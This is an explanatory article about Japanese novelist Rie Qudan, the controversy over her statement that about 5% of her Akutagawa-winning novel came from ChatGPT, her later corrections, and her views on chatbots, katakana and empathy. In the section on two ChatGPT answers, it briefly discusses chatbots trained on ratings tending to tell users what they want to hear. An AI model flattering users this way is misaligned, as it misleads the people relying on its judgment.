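# Rie Qudan on generative AI, creativity and writing with machines

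## Who is Rie Qudan, and what did she say about ChatGPT when she won the Akutagawa Prize?

Rie Qudan (born in Saitama in 1990) is a Japanese novelist. On 17 January 2024 she won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new literary writers, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, a short novel about an architect who designs a comfortable prison. At the press conference she said that about 5% of the text came straight from generative AI. Newspapers abroad reported the remark within two days, and interviewers were still asking her about it years later.

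Qudan worked as a laboratory assistant after university. In 2021 her first published story, "Warui ongaku" ("Bad Music"), won the newcomer's award of the literary magazine *Bungakukai*. She received an earlier Akutagawa nomination for *Schoolgirl*, as well as a Ministry of Education prize for new artists in 2023. In November 2023 the publisher Kodansha (2023) named her one of two winners of the Noma Literary New Face Prize, for "Shi o kaku uma" ("The Horse that Writes Poetry").

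Her surname would normally be romanized as Kudan, and most English reports from January 2024 use that spelling. She spells it Qudan, and wrote in the March 2024 issue of *Bungakukai* that she had no intention of accepting any other spelling.

The Akutagawa Prize dates from 1935 and recognises emerging writers of what Japanese critics call "pure literature". Twice a year, nine judges choose from a shortlist of stories, typically short or novella-length, already published in literary magazines. The winner receives ¥1 million, a pocket watch and a great deal of press coverage. The judges can also decline to name a winner, which they have done 33 times, according to Publishers Weekly's *Get to Know the Akutagawa and Naoki Prizes* (2026).

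ChatGPT was very new when Qudan wrote the book. Released by the American company OpenAI in November 2022, it is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue and answer text. The user types a prompt (a question or an instruction) and gets prose back within seconds. The magazine *Shinchō* printed *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* before the first book edition (2024), in time for the prize round covering the second half of 2023, so Qudan must have used the chatbot in roughly its first year.

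### The novel

The story takes place in a slightly different Tokyo, where the city built the stadium that the architect Zaha Hadid designed for the 2020 Olympics. In reality, the Japanese government dropped the design in 2015. In the story, a theorist named Masaki Seto has persuaded the country that criminals are victims of the circumstances they grew up in. He wants people to call them *Homo miserabilis* instead of criminals, in contrast to *Homo felix*, the lucky people whose stable homes and money kept them out of trouble.

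This leads to a plan for a high-rise prison in the Shinjuku Gyoen garden, next to the stadium. The nippon.com review *"Tokyo Sympathy Tower": Building a New Babel* (2024) describes a 71-storey tower, finished in 2030, where inmates wear what they like, drink coffee, read and watch DVDs. Life there is so pleasant that nobody has chosen to leave, even after finishing their sentence. Admission depends on a Sympathy Test, and AI decides the outcome. The blurb of the Chinese edition of the novel (2025) invites readers to take the test and states that anyone whom a wretched life has pushed off the right path qualifies.

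The architect is Sara Machina (some reports write Makina), who is 37 when she starts on the design. Like everyone around her, she consults AI-built, a fictional chatbot much like ChatGPT. *Akutagawa Prize #170*, a close reading of the novel on a University of Oregon blog, describes how people talk to an AI before they begin a project, check facts with it and have it translate their interviews. Its makers have programmed it to choose the least offensive wording. Machina has an "internal censor" who interrupts her thoughts to ask whether she is using the right word. The blog suggests that she acquired it by learning to anticipate the machine's objections.

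Machina dislikes the AI. In one passage she compares it to a man who explains things she never asked about, and she complains that it gets away with stealing words. The nippon.com reviewer imagines that Qudan thinks the same. That is a guess, but Qudan's own comments partly support it. She said in January 2024 that when ChatGPT failed to answer as she expected, she sometimes gave her own feelings to the main character. Some of Machina's irritation may well have started as Qudan's, but that doesn't mean any particular line of Machina's states Qudan's opinion.

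The book's central quarrel is about katakana. Written Japanese combines Chinese characters with two phonetic scripts, and writers use katakana, one of the two, mainly for words of foreign origin. Such words can sound softer or vaguer than older Japanese ones. On the plans for a hall, Machina labels the gender-neutral toilets *zenseibetsu toire*, roughly "all-gender toilets", and finds the label corrected to *jendāresu toire*, from the English "genderless". She thinks people use a foreign word when they are afraid of giving offence, and that it avoids offence because it means so little to them.

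The tower's official name has the same trouble. *Shinpashī tawā Tōkyō* is simply the English "Sympathy Tower Tokyo" spelled out in katakana. Takuto, the shop assistant fifteen years her junior whom Machina is seeing, thinks it hideous and proposes *Tōkyō-to dōjō-tō*, which means the same, uses Chinese characters and is nearly a tongue-twister. That became the novel's Japanese title. (Readers disagree about who is to blame for the katakana version: nippon.com has Machina thinking of it herself, while on the Oregon blog's reading the government imposes it and she recoils.)

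Machina has reason to want better words, and she never doubts that looking for them is right. The Oregon blog points out that a man she knew and liked once raped her, and she could not get anyone in authority to call it rape. This makes the novel harder to read as simply a satire on polite language, even though Qudan has since criticised katakana vocabulary in her own name.

### The five percent remark

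The Japan Times gave the fullest English version of what Qudan said on 17 January. She said she had written the novel by "making full use of a generative AI like ChatGPT", and that "probably about 5% of the whole text is written directly from the generative AI". In a report that ran in the Taipei Times, the French agency AFP reported her as saying that this share of the book "quoted verbatim" sentences that the AI had generated. She was speaking to the press on the day of the decision. Several reports place the remark at an award ceremony, but according to the *Asahi Shimbun*, the ceremony was not due until February.

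"Full use" describes how Qudan worked on the whole novel, while the 5% covers only wording that she copied. "Probably about" shows that she was estimating aloud, without a word count. A reader who conflates the two claims would think that a chatbot wrote most of the novel. Qudan soon said that the 5% figure had been too high.

She also spoke about her future use of AI, though the English wording varies a good deal with the translator. The Japan Times quotes her as wanting to "work well with them to express my creativity". AFP reports that she hoped for "good relationships" with AI and wanted to "unleash my creativity". The CNN report that CTV News carried as *The winner of a prestigious Japanese literary award has confirmed AI helped write her book* says she planned to "continue to profit from the use of AI". These look like three translations of one Japanese sentence. If so, the mercenary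 tone of "profit" probably comes from the translation, since neither of the other versions has it.

On the same day, the *Asahi Shimbun* used a different remark of hers in its headline, that she wants to write for herself even if AI is better at it. Few of the foreign reports included this. They more often mentioned her disclosure that she took private troubles to ChatGPT that she felt unable to discuss with anyone else.

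Her comments on language got even less attention. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel* repeats one she made to reporters after winning, which The Times of London had printed. She said that words had "expanded without limit" in recent years and now allowed any number of interpretations, and that she wanted to use them with care. Richard Lloyd Parry, who wrote The Times's report, connected this with her use of ChatGPT. He wrote that the novel is partly about "soft and fuzzy words" that muddle ideas of justice, and that she used the chatbot to reproduce them. By his account, she chose it for this fault in its prose rather than to save labour.

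### Headlines and objections

Most of the foreign headlines made Qudan's statement sound like a confession. Vice ran *Winner of Japan's Top Literary Prize Admits She Used ChatGPT*. The Daily Beast ran *Novelist Scoops Literary Prize—Then Reveals She Used ChatGPT*, over an article that called the chatbot a ghostwriter and suggested the judges might be embarrassed. Li (2024) gave the 5% figure in the first paragraph of *Japanese author used ChatGPT to write an award-winning novel*, on the news site Semafor, but someone who saw only the headline could have thought Qudan used ChatGPT for the whole book.

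Qudan's remarks came at a bad time, when many authors were already objecting to how AI companies used their work. During 2023, John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R. R. Martin had joined a class action accusing OpenAI of training its models on their books without permission, and more than 10,000 authors had signed an open letter asking AI companies for consent and payment. Some people on social media called Qudan's method disrespectful to novelists who wrote without a chatbot. Others thought it morally questionable, doubted that she deserved the prize, or worried about what would become of literature if AI could compete for its top awards. AFP quoted one X user who couldn't decide whether using AI skillfully counted as talent.

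She had defenders from the start. Some admired the work she had put into trying different prompts. Others pointed out that some passages in the novel are meant to be a chatbot's replies, and that ChatGPT's words would be easier to defend there than elsewhere. The second point is a good answer to the charge that she passed off a machine's prose as her own, provided the copied text appears only in those replies, but it doesn't address writers' objections to how OpenAI trained the model.

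It also doesn't answer the objection of a veteran editor who spoke to the Japanese agency Kyodo, as reported in AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*. The editor wanted to be told about AI use in advance, much as one expects citations, because it is hard to detect and readers who learn of it later may feel cheated. That complaint seems more durable, since it applies to one page of copied text as much as to fifty. Another Japanese competition, the Hoshi Shinichi Award for science fiction, let entrants use AI if they kept records of the process and did not submit AI text verbatim. *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, as Qudan described it at the press conference, would have broken the rule against verbatim text. The critic Akira Okawada told Kyodo that many authors were already getting help from AI with themes and structure, which readers would be unlikely to notice.

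AI Business compared her case with that of Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though the two have little in common. Shen used AI to generate an entire science fiction story with 66 prompts in about three hours, then cut it from 43,000 words to 6,000. The story won a second prize in a provincial Chinese contest in 2023. A contest official knew it was AI-generated but didn't tell the judges, as an experiment, and three of the six voted for it.

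### The judges

Nearly every report contrasted the AI remark with the judges' praise. AFP reported that a judge called the novel "almost flawless" and "universally enjoyable", while CNN attributed "practically flawless" to committee members in general. The Daily Beast named one judge, the novelist Shuichi Yoshida, who told The Times that the work was flawless and that it was difficult to find any faults in it. The phrases are so similar that they may all come from Yoshida. The book did win the panel's vote, but "flawless" is weak evidence of what each of the nine judges thought.

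Two judges commented publicly on the use of AI. Keiichiro Hirano, also a novelist, wrote on X that people had misunderstood the account of how the book was written and that the committee did not see Qudan's use of AI as a problem. He said anyone who read the novel would find generative AI in it, and that such use would cause problems in future but this book was not such a case. In *Japan author sparks debate after revealing she used AI in book*, a Kyodo report published by the South China Morning Post, Yoshida said AI had hardly come up in the judging and the panel may have seen it as "just another character in the story".

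Yoshida and Hirano both spoke after the press conference. The judges had read a novel in which people question a chatbot and it answers, but neither man said the panel knew when it voted that some of those answers came word for word from ChatGPT. Yoshida's comment suggests the question never came up. Hirano's "not a problem" could mean that the judges knew and didn't mind, or that they found out later and didn't mind. The second reading fits Yoshida's comment better.

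A later report leaves it unclear whether the judges discussed Qudan's use of AI. In March 2025 the Japanese broadcaster NHK looked back at the prize. According to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Author Who Won Award Using 2% ChatGPT*, NHK reported the panel's view that AI use "was not an issue during the evaluation". This could mean that the judges discussed it and had no objection, or that they never considered it. The Society for the Promotion of Japanese Literature, which runs the prize, declined to comment when AFP asked in January 2024.

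Qudan kept the prize. Jesse Kirkwood's English translation of the book came out in the United States in September 2025. By the time the Japanese paperback came out on 22 April 2026, the publisher, Shinchosha, had announced editions in 16 countries, in a release reproduced as Washinmura's *Akutagawa Prize-Winning Novel 'Tokyo Sympathy Tower' (Rie Qudan) to be Released* (2026).

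## How much of the novel did ChatGPT write, and how did she use it?

Qudan later told journalists that ChatGPT wrote about a page of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* at most, and that she reworked nearly all of that text. She said she used the chatbot more as an adviser, and that her discomfort with its answers gave her part of the idea for the book. Nobody else seems to have compared the novel with what ChatGPT gave her.

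### From five percent to one sentence

At the press conference, she said about 5% of the text came directly from AI (The Japan Times, 2024). She corrected herself soon afterwards, but the remark had already spread widely on social media. In comments that AI Business took from Kyodo, she said she had used generated text only for AI-built's replies and had altered it so that it wouldn't disrupt the flow. On rereading, she found that this text "barely makes up a whole page", and she thought her earlier comments had been "overblown".

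Qudan gave a much fuller explanation in October 2024, when the Japanese education magazine *Career Guidance* interviewed her for an issue on how people in different jobs see AI. She said that she had put things misleadingly and had used only one sentence of ChatGPT's verbatim, the first in a long reply that AI-built gives to a question from Machina. But she had also asked ChatGPT for advice while working on the book. She said she had blurted out the 5% figure because that was roughly how much of the work AI felt like altogether.

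In March 2025, NHK put the AI-generated sentences at under 2% of the novel, according to Asia Business Daily, but it isn't clear who counted them. That July, Qudan told nippon.com that she had come up with the 5% figure on the spot (Itakura, 2025, *Qudan Rie*). A month later, The Guardian's *Author Rie Qudan* (2025) reported that she called the 5% only an approximation.

Converting these statements into page counts requires the book's length. Sumability's *Japanese author wins top literary prize using AI*, a bare summary of a news article, reports that one of the book's 144 pages was AI-generated. This is a weak source, but the results would be almost the same for an edition ten pages shorter.

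| Date | Source | Amount of AI text | In a book of 144 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | The Japan Times | About 5%, directly from AI | About 7 pages |
| Soon after | AI Business | Barely a page, edited | Under 0.7% |
| October 2024 | *Career Guidance* | One sentence unchanged | Roughly 0.1% |
| March 2025 | Asia Business Daily, from NHK | Under 2% (not attributed to Qudan) | Under 3 pages |
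| July 2025 | Itakura | 5% was a figure made up on the spot | No new figure |
| August 2025 | The Guardian | 5% was an approximation | No new figure |

The first figure is at least seven times the second. The October 2024 figure is based on a sentence that fills about a fifth of a page, which would be long. Even that sentence would be only 1/720 of the book, so 5% would be 36 times the share of the text she left unchanged.

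### Which accounts fit together

Most of these numbers can be true at once, because they measure different things. ChatGPT could have supplied one sentence that Qudan left alone and most of a page that she rewrote, while the 5% was her impression of how much it had helped with the book overall. NHK's "under 2%" leaves room for a page. A number can also be both a felt share and something she came up with on the spot. Even "approximation" fits, if she meant an approximation of the help she had received. (It is the Guardian's paraphrase, from a video call in which her translator interpreted some of the questions and answers.)

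If only a page of the novel came from ChatGPT, then Qudan's first remark, that AI had directly written about 5% of the text, was wrong. Translation doesn't seem to explain the error, because the interviewer for *Career Guidance* repeated the remark to her in Japanese as a statement about using AI's *bunshō*, meaning its prose or sentences. Qudan replied that she had expressed herself misleadingly, and didn't say that anyone had misquoted her.

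The two corrections of 2024 also differ. In the first, Qudan describes about a page of borrowed and altered text. In the second, she mentions the one unaltered sentence and goes straight on to the advice, so someone who read only that interview might think she had invented the rest of AI-built's long reply, when she may have rewritten it from ChatGPT's answer. Itakura describes Qudan's exchanges with AI as material for AI-built's responses, which suggests rewriting. How much of a sentence a writer has to change before it counts as hers is debatable, so two people could honestly reach quite different totals for the same page.

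The website Nspirement, citing "a later interview", says Qudan used AI "verbatim" in the places where Machina seeks direct answers, which sounds like more than one sentence. It quotes her as saying that an AI's words were necessary in those scenes and had "a really good effect". This agrees with the London Times's explanation, relayed by Smithsonian magazine, that she wanted the chatbot for its soft and fuzzy vocabulary. The long interview in *Career Guidance* is better evidence of how much AI text she used.

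From the first correction onwards, the accounts agree that the generated text is in AI-built's side of the conversations. Her defenders' argument in January 2024 depended on that. But journalists went on assuming that ChatGPT had written all of the chatbot's side. In May 2025 The Japan Times still reported that she had taken the bot's half of the dialogue directly from ChatGPT and that it made up about 5% of the novel. In a Bloomberg Opinion column that September, *The novel that turned ChatGPT panic into art*, Thorbecke (2025) also equated the 5% with the chatbot's output. If Qudan's October 2024 account is right, most of that output is not in ChatGPT's exact words. Foreign journalists could easily have missed an interview in a Japanese education magazine, but her first correction had been available in English for more than a year.

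Readers can't tell from the style alone which passages ChatGPT wrote. Qudan told *Career Guidance* that when the architect, Machina, gives a presentation late in the book, her speech came out sounding just like generative AI, because Machina picks model phrases that nobody could criticise. If AI text appears only in AI-built's replies, then Qudan wrote that speech herself.

Qudan doesn't appear to have published a log of her ChatGPT sessions for the novel, which would show what she copied and what she changed. She did release the prompts for "Kage no ame" ("Shadow Rain"), a 2025 story that AI mostly wrote. Asking ChatGPT Machina's questions now would prove little, because its wording varies each time and OpenAI has replaced the models it used in 2023.

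### Advice

Qudan first used ChatGPT for encouragement. She told Itakura that she tried it out of curiosity when it was making headlines and she felt unsure of her future as a writer. She asked it how to get back up when she was feeling down. The answer was much better than she had expected, and she compared it to a psychiatrist's advice column.

She gave *Career Guidance* similar examples from the months after her previous book failed to reach the Akutagawa shortlist. She asked ChatGPT whether there was any point in going on writing when her novels didn't sell, and whether being a novelist wasn't a wonderful profession. It replied that it was, which cheered her up, though she admitted she was easily pleased. None of these answers appears to have gone into the novel, but they got her into the habit of talking to the chatbot.

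Two other uses were closer to the writing itself. Qudan asked ChatGPT how readers might feel if a certain kind of person appeared in the story, and she used it to sort out her thoughts before meetings with her editor. She hasn't given an example of a character she changed because of an answer, so it's unclear how much the advice affected the book. It could have mattered more than the page of borrowed text. For instance, if a reply persuaded her to drop a character, neither the finished novel nor a count of copied words would show it.

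Itakura states that Qudan used her interactions with AI "only as material" for the chatbot's replies. This agrees with the other accounts if it refers only to the novel's text, but it can't be right about everything she did with ChatGPT. She had already described the advice in *Career Guidance*, and in Itakura's own article she says that her conversations with AI gave her the idea for the novel.

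### Inspiration

That idea came from her disappointment with ChatGPT. The more she talked to it, the more she noticed how the exchanges differed from a conversation between two people. She told Itakura she thought "an interesting chemical reaction" might follow if she could express this discomfort in a novel.

Qudan put some of the discomfort into the novel's dialogue. CTV News reported that she gave Machina her own reaction to an unexpected reply from ChatGPT. ChatGPT prompted those lines but didn't supply their wording, so they wouldn't belong in any count of AI text.

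Qudan seems to have exaggerated her feelings in the novel. The interviewer for *Career Guidance* read out a harsh passage about AI stealing words and feeling no shame at its ignorance, and asked whether it reflected her own opinion. She said she sometimes thought something similar but wasn't as critical.

She has gone further, telling NHK in an interview quoted by The Japan Times that the whole book "really started with chatGPT". The claim has some basis, since she has traced the novel to an evening when she asked the chatbot what her editor had meant by a parting remark, and its suggestions for naming a modern prison helped give her the theme of language.

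But much of the novel has other origins. She told The Guardian that one trigger was public sympathy for the man who shot the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She already wanted to write about a prison when she and her editor got talking about architecture. According to Itakura, the phrase "the return of the Tower of Babel" came to her before the rest of the story. She also read many books by architects. Another influence was *The Temple of the Golden Pavilion*, Yukio Mishima's novel about the burning of a Kyoto temple.

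Qudan's *Rising early, moving quickly*, an essay about a trip to Vietnam in November 2025, adds another source for the novel. Someone in Hanoi asked why she had wanted to write about a prison, and she remembered visiting Hỏa Lò, a former colonial prison in the city, ten years earlier. She was startled to realise that the visit might have shaped the novel. The origin she mentions depends a good deal on what people ask her, and interviewers mostly ask about AI.

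### Why she said 5%

Qudan told *Career Guidance* that the remark was unguarded, though people often suggest to her that she was courting controversy. She had grown up with new technology and could touch-type in her first years of primary school. She was also a bookish girl who loved Mishima and Osamu Dazai, and she never saw computers as a threat to that. She considered generative AI one more tool, so she answered innocently, which she thinks sharpened the contrast with other people's expectations. Her explanation is plausible, because a writer seeking publicity would have had little reason to lower the number while it was still making news.

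Qudan was glad the coverage had brought the novel to a wider range of readers, but she worried about the younger ones. She was sorry if any of them had read only the headlines and concluded that they could write a novel just by using generative AI. The experience had taught her how hard it is to convey what she means in a few words.

Qudan told Itakura that for a year or so after the prize, despite the corrections, interviewers kept asking exactly which parts were the 5% and how it had felt to use AI for them. She never felt confident that she had answered well or explained the distance she felt between herself and the AI.

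By the end of 2025, the attention bothered Qudan less. In the essay on Vietnam, she recalls reeling when the remark spread around the world, but she is grateful for the people and places it has led her to. She was uncomfortable with the label "AI novelist" at first but now feels something close to affection for it.

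## What does she think chatbots do to language and to empathy?

Qudan thinks chatbots produce inoffensive words that can hide what people mean, but she notices the same habit in politicians and in her own main character. She finds comfort from a chatbot weaker than comfort from a person, because a chatbot has no desires and its words aren't meant for anyone in particular. She also hopes that AI might help people quarrel less, which is harder to reconcile with her other views.

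### Names for a prison

Her main example dates from her early work on the novel. As she told *Career Guidance* in October 2024, she asked ChatGPT what one might call a prison if one updated it to fit modern values. It produced a row of katakana names, among them "Recovery Center" and "Second Chance Center". They struck her as glib, and it felt wrong that so many had appeared in an instant. Then it occurred to her that people also use katakana when they want to keep a conversation harmless, so the list suited the times. She thought a novel could do something interesting with that. (She came up with "Sympathy Tower" herself. According to the Oregon blog, it wasn't among ChatGPT's suggestions.)

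The name "Second Chance Center" describes what people can hope for from the building but omits that the residents committed crimes and can't leave. It also makes anyone who objects to the place seem to object to second chances.

She had already described the exchange to NHK in February 2024. Borkina (2026) draws on that interview in *Tokyo Sympathy Tower by Qudan Rie*, an article in the Russian Japanology Review. By this account, every suggested name was in katakana, and Qudan began to think about how a "flood of careless, superficial words" eventually corrupts society. That is much stronger than what she told *Career Guidance* eight months later. The article first appeared in Russian, so the quotation is a translation of a translation, and its exact wording doesn't deserve much weight.

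Still, she made a similar point in a September 2024 email interview for Korea JoongAng Daily's *Society, crime and punishment critiqued in Japanese author Rie Kudan's Sympathy Tower*. She said she was always wary (the paper printed "weary") of political correctness limiting language "and ultimately the human mind".

In the novel she takes this fear to an extreme. According to *Sympathy Tower Tokyo by Rie Qudan, translated by Jesse Kirkwood* (2026), a review in the magazine Locus, new residents of the tower are told to use words only to make themselves and others happy, and to forget all the rest. Takuto, who goes to work there, finds the residents mostly silent.

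### The same habit in people

ChatGPT learned Japanese from text that people wrote, so its list of prison names partly shows how they already write. Qudan seems to see it this way. She told The Guardian in August 2025 that AI can "reflect human thought processes in interesting ways", and in the same interview she directed her sharpest criticism of katakana at politicians.

A month earlier the far-right party Sanseito had won 14 seats in the upper house of parliament, where it previously held one. It campaigned on the slogan "Japanese people first", using the English word "first" written in katakana. Qudan said that this replaces a lot of negative associations with neutral ones and doesn't "trigger people in the same way". She was sure the party did this deliberately, and said that when someone uses katakana, "we should ask: what are they trying to hide?"

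Her reading is plausible, though the party could also have chosen the English word because it recalls Donald Trump's "America first".

She also described a gap, unrelated to AI or katakana, between what Japanese people think and what they say. Twelve years earlier, she had introduced a foreign boyfriend to her parents, and her mother panicked. Qudan had never thought of her mother as someone who discriminated against foreigners, and said the reaction might have been the biggest shock of her life.

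She was much milder about katakana in *Both Freed and Constrained by Words*, a World Literature Today interview from after the English translation came out. She said that younger people go out of their way to use it, that it gives a refined impression, and that most new apartment and commercial buildings have katakana names. Many Japanese people used to resist it as Machina does, but she sees less of that now and thinks using katakana has become more natural and even more "Japanese".

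The two interviews are more consistent than they seem. She also told The Guardian that her generation doesn't question katakana, and people are less likely to question a slogan if its wording looks normal. But her advice to ask what someone is hiding whenever they use katakana is too broad, since it would apply even to the names of new apartment blocks.

Officials can also soften the language of prisons without any foreign words. Qudan told World Literature Today about a newspaper report from February 2024, after the novel came out, that the Ministry of Justice would start referring to everyone in prisons and detention centres by surname plus the polite *-san*. She mentioned it as evidence that a prison like her tower is possible.

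Qudan's interest in approved vocabulary predates ChatGPT. In "Bad Music", her 2021 debut, a senior teacher corrects a colleague for saying "the music room" instead of "the scene" after an incident there. In *Little Idiosyncrasies and Large Language Models*, an essay in the Sydney Review of Books, Suter says Qudan's earlier fiction gently mocks people like the senior teacher, but thinks *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* largely shares Machina's purism about Japanese. That may be true of the novel, but Qudan took a different attitude in World Literature Today.

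### A speech nobody could criticise

Qudan noticed a chatbot's emptiness in her own writing as well. She told *Career Guidance* that Machina's lines grew duller as the book went on, and that the speech in which Machina presents her design sounded very much like generative AI and felt hollow to her. Takuto reacts to the speech the same way in the story. The Locus review quotes him calling it a "model answer" and "an aggregate of the average hopes and desires of everyone in the world". Machina fills the speech with words like "equality", "empathy" and "coexistence", and keeps her doubts about the project to herself.

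Critics tend to link the change to Machina's conversations with AI. European Review of Books' *Psychopaths and AI never know when to shut up* argues that the more she talks with AI-built, the more she seems to talk like it. Borkina follows the change to the end of the novel, where Machina decides that she and the AI are the same, though they differ in some respects.

Qudan's own explanation is that Machina was avoiding criticism. That doesn't require a chatbot, since an ambitious architect could have given much the same speech in 1990.

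Qudan told World Literature Today that she herself usually feels she has to say the right thing. Since she became a professional writer in 2021, she has noticed a gap between her personal feelings and what she says as an author. Because her words now have some influence, she feels as if she is confining herself in "a prison of language". She said Machina's conflicts reflect her own experiences to some degree.

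One question raised on the Oregon blog is why humans made AI so sensitive in the first place, if its sensitivities are changing how people in the novel express themselves. Qudan doesn't seem to have answered this directly, but her account of Machina suggests an answer. A company that wants everyone to use its chatbot has the same reason to avoid upsetting anyone as an architect in a competition does.

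The Locus reviewer has a different complaint, that the novel equates inclusive language with meaningless language, perhaps with implications Qudan didn't intend. This seems fair, because some changes in wording let people say more than they could before. A broader understanding of the word "rape", for example, would have helped Machina. Qudan's criticism is more convincing when applied to words that hardly anyone understands than to careful language in general.

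### Her characters' attacks on AI

The characters are harder on AI than Qudan is. In the passage that *Career Guidance* read out to her, Machina calls AI a thief of words and says it lacks the strength to face its own weakness. Another character, whom The Guardian doesn't name, pities the chatbot as "condemned to an empty life" of repeating other people's words without understanding them. This is probably Takuto, since Borkina says he sympathizes with AI even though he can see this makes no sense.

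Qudan only partly agrees with Machina. She sees AI as something people use to get past the limits of their abilities, and she never meant to make it the villain. She doesn't appear to have commented on Machina's pity for the chatbot. That pity seems inconsistent with her view that AI has no desires, since a chatbot that wants nothing can hardly be disappointed with its life.

In the 2026 conference paper *Between Creativity and Control*, Oberwinkler argues that Qudan is consistently sceptical of AI's ability with language and particularly critical of its heavy use of loanwords. The evidence on loanwords is mixed. Qudan found the prison names glib but thought they suited the times, and she has since said that katakana feels natural. The evidence for her scepticism about AI prose in general is stronger. She admired the first advice ChatGPT gave her, but most of her praise is for what people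 might do with the technology rather than for its writing.

She also puts some of the blame on users. According to Thorbecke, she told NHK that the biggest problem is people using AI out of laziness, which she warned could erode consciousness and cognition.

### Desire and the body

Machina's hollow speech led Qudan to a more general idea about how people differ from AI. Put in order, the argument she gave *Career Guidance* goes roughly like this:

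1. People speak and write because they want something. Qudan writes novels because she wants to express herself, whatever anyone says about it. She thinks humanity has developed because people wanted to improve their lives or to understand one another.
2. Feeling a desire requires a body.
3. AI has no body, so it has no desires.
4. Its answers may be rational, but they are an average of what people say, and nobody means them for the person who asked.

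Qudan said that the presence of desire is one difference among many, and she left readers to connect the missing body with the missing desire.

The second step is the weakest, because she offered little support for it. She did say that some kinds of intelligence come only through the body, such as sensing which prose is pleasant to read. She put skin and pores into the novel's important scenes because she wanted living bodies next to inorganic things like AI. In July 2025 she told Itakura that her prose had changed as she exercised and became leaner. This might show that bodies affect style, but it doesn't show that something without a body can't want anything.

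In June 2025 she gave a different reason in *Without Zaha Hadid’s stadium in Tokyo, the Sympathy Tower would never have* (2025), an email interview with the Italian architecture magazine Domus. She had tried to make an AI write a story from its own desire instead of hers. She failed, and she thought this was because AI is trained to fulfil its user's desires. This matters for her argument because a company could change a chatbot's training much more easily than it could give the chatbot a body.

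The fourth step has a problem too. In her third year of junior high school, Qudan stopped attending and had no friends she could turn to. She told Itakura that her most meaningful communication was with books, and that for nearly a decade she communicated mostly with dead people, especially Mishima. He died twenty years before she was born, so he can't have written for her in particular. If she could still find his novels meaningful, the problem with ChatGPT's words can't only be that they aren't for her alone. One difference, in her view, is that Mishima wanted to say something.

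### Two answers from ChatGPT

Qudan has told two stories that test the argument. In the first, ChatGPT agreed with her that being a novelist was a wonderful profession. She admitted to *Career Guidance* that anyone could have said so, but she took heart from thinking of the reply as the average human answer, drawn from an enormous amount of data. After several such exchanges, she began to feel that something was missing because the words hadn't come out of a relationship between two people.

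Her later comment to Domus about AI fulfilling the user's desires probably describes this answer better than "average" does. She wanted to hear that her profession was wonderful, and ChatGPT told her it was. She had asked a leading question, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its replies, which can reward agreement. A survey of novelists might have given her a gloomier average.

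The second story is about an editor she calls S. At their second meeting, they had a lively conversation about architecture over dinner. As they parted, S asked her to get on with the manuscript and added that this was all S had come to say. It sounded so businesslike that Qudan wondered whether only she had enjoyed the evening. At home she asked ChatGPT what S had really meant. Its reply described strong enthusiasm and a sense of urgency. Reassured, she decided to take S's words at face value and start writing.

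Once the two had come to trust each other, S explained the remark to Qudan. S had known that Qudan was discouraged because her previous book had missed the Akutagawa shortlist, and had only wanted to tell her to keep writing. Qudan now thinks of the remark as warm. She used the story to urge high-school students to talk with real people and build relationships they could have with nobody else.

The story only partly supports her. ChatGPT's answer did not mention that S made the remark out of concern for her, which she learned from S. Yet ChatGPT's interpretation was closer to the truth than Qudan's, even though she had just spent an evening with S. That may have been luck. A chatbot that tends to give pleasing answers might also have told her that a bored editor was enthusiastic, and Qudan would have felt just as reassured.

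AFP's *Japan literary star not ashamed to use ChatGPT* reported that Qudan confided thoughts to AI that she couldn't share with anyone else. The chatbot may have been easier to talk to because it had no relationship with her, even though this also made its encouragement feel thin.

### Could AI help people stay calm?

Qudan doesn't assume that people understand each other well without machines. She told Domus that some of the public had felt for the man who shot Shinzo Abe, "but it was sympathy, not empathy", and that three years later nobody talked about it any more. She didn't define either word, but she seems to mean that people felt sorry for him without really trying to see things from his position.

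In October 2024, *Career Guidance* asked her what people might be like once AI had helped them past their limits. She found the question hard. She said people can't always control their emotions with their heads or easily consider someone whose position is different from their own, and that these emotions start conflicts. She thought of her parents, who divorced when she was in junior high school. She still wonders whether things would have gone differently if they had been a little calmer, or if she had handled them better. She imagined that with technical help, including AI, people might stay somewhat calmer and settle their conflicts bit by bit.

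This can be consistent with her doubts, provided that AI helps people prepare to talk and leaves the talking to them. On the evening with S, for example, ChatGPT calmed Qudan down, which stopped her from brooding over a misunderstanding. S explained the remark later. A chatbot doesn't need to have a body or care about anyone to help in this way.

Her argument gives her some reason to be careful, though. She believes that desire moves people to understand one another and that emotion makes them fight, but desire and emotion may be hard to separate. Machina calms everyone by saying nothing they could dislike, and Qudan found the result empty. If a chatbot had rewritten her parents' arguments in that style, they might have fought less without learning what each other wanted.

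A chatbot that explained people's words without changing them would suit Qudan better. She told Korea JoongAng Daily that her parents came from different parts of Japan, with very different accents and word choices, and that there was a deep "disconnect" between them. She read a great deal and began writing because she wanted to understand it. A chatbot could perhaps have explained to one parent what the other meant by a phrase, as ChatGPT tried to do with the editor's phrase.

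## Is AI a tool or a partner for her, and will she go on writing with it?

Qudan calls AI a tool. Other people use the words "partner" and "collaborator", although she has talked about getting on well with AI and coexisting with it. When she won the Akutagawa Prize, she said she would keep using AI. Since then she has published one story that AI mostly wrote, at a magazine's suggestion, and she doesn't appear to have announced another.

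### Tool, partner or collaborator

Her descriptions of AI vary with the occasion:

| Date | How she described AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Something she wants "good relationships" with | AFP, in the Taipei Times |
| October 2024 | A tool, for getting past the limits of human ability | *Career Guidance* |
| August 2025 | A source of inspiration that can reflect human thought | The Guardian |
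| Reported September 2025 | A way for writers to reach "collective" knowledge | Thorbecke, from an NHK interview |
| After her Vietnam trip of November 2025 | Something that has carried her body to distant places | Qudan's own essay |

The October 2024 description deserves the most weight because the magazine printed it in Japanese, so the word *dōgu* (tool) is her own. "Good relationships" sounds warmer, but that wording depends on the translator, and The Japan Times's version, "work well with", would also suit a tool.

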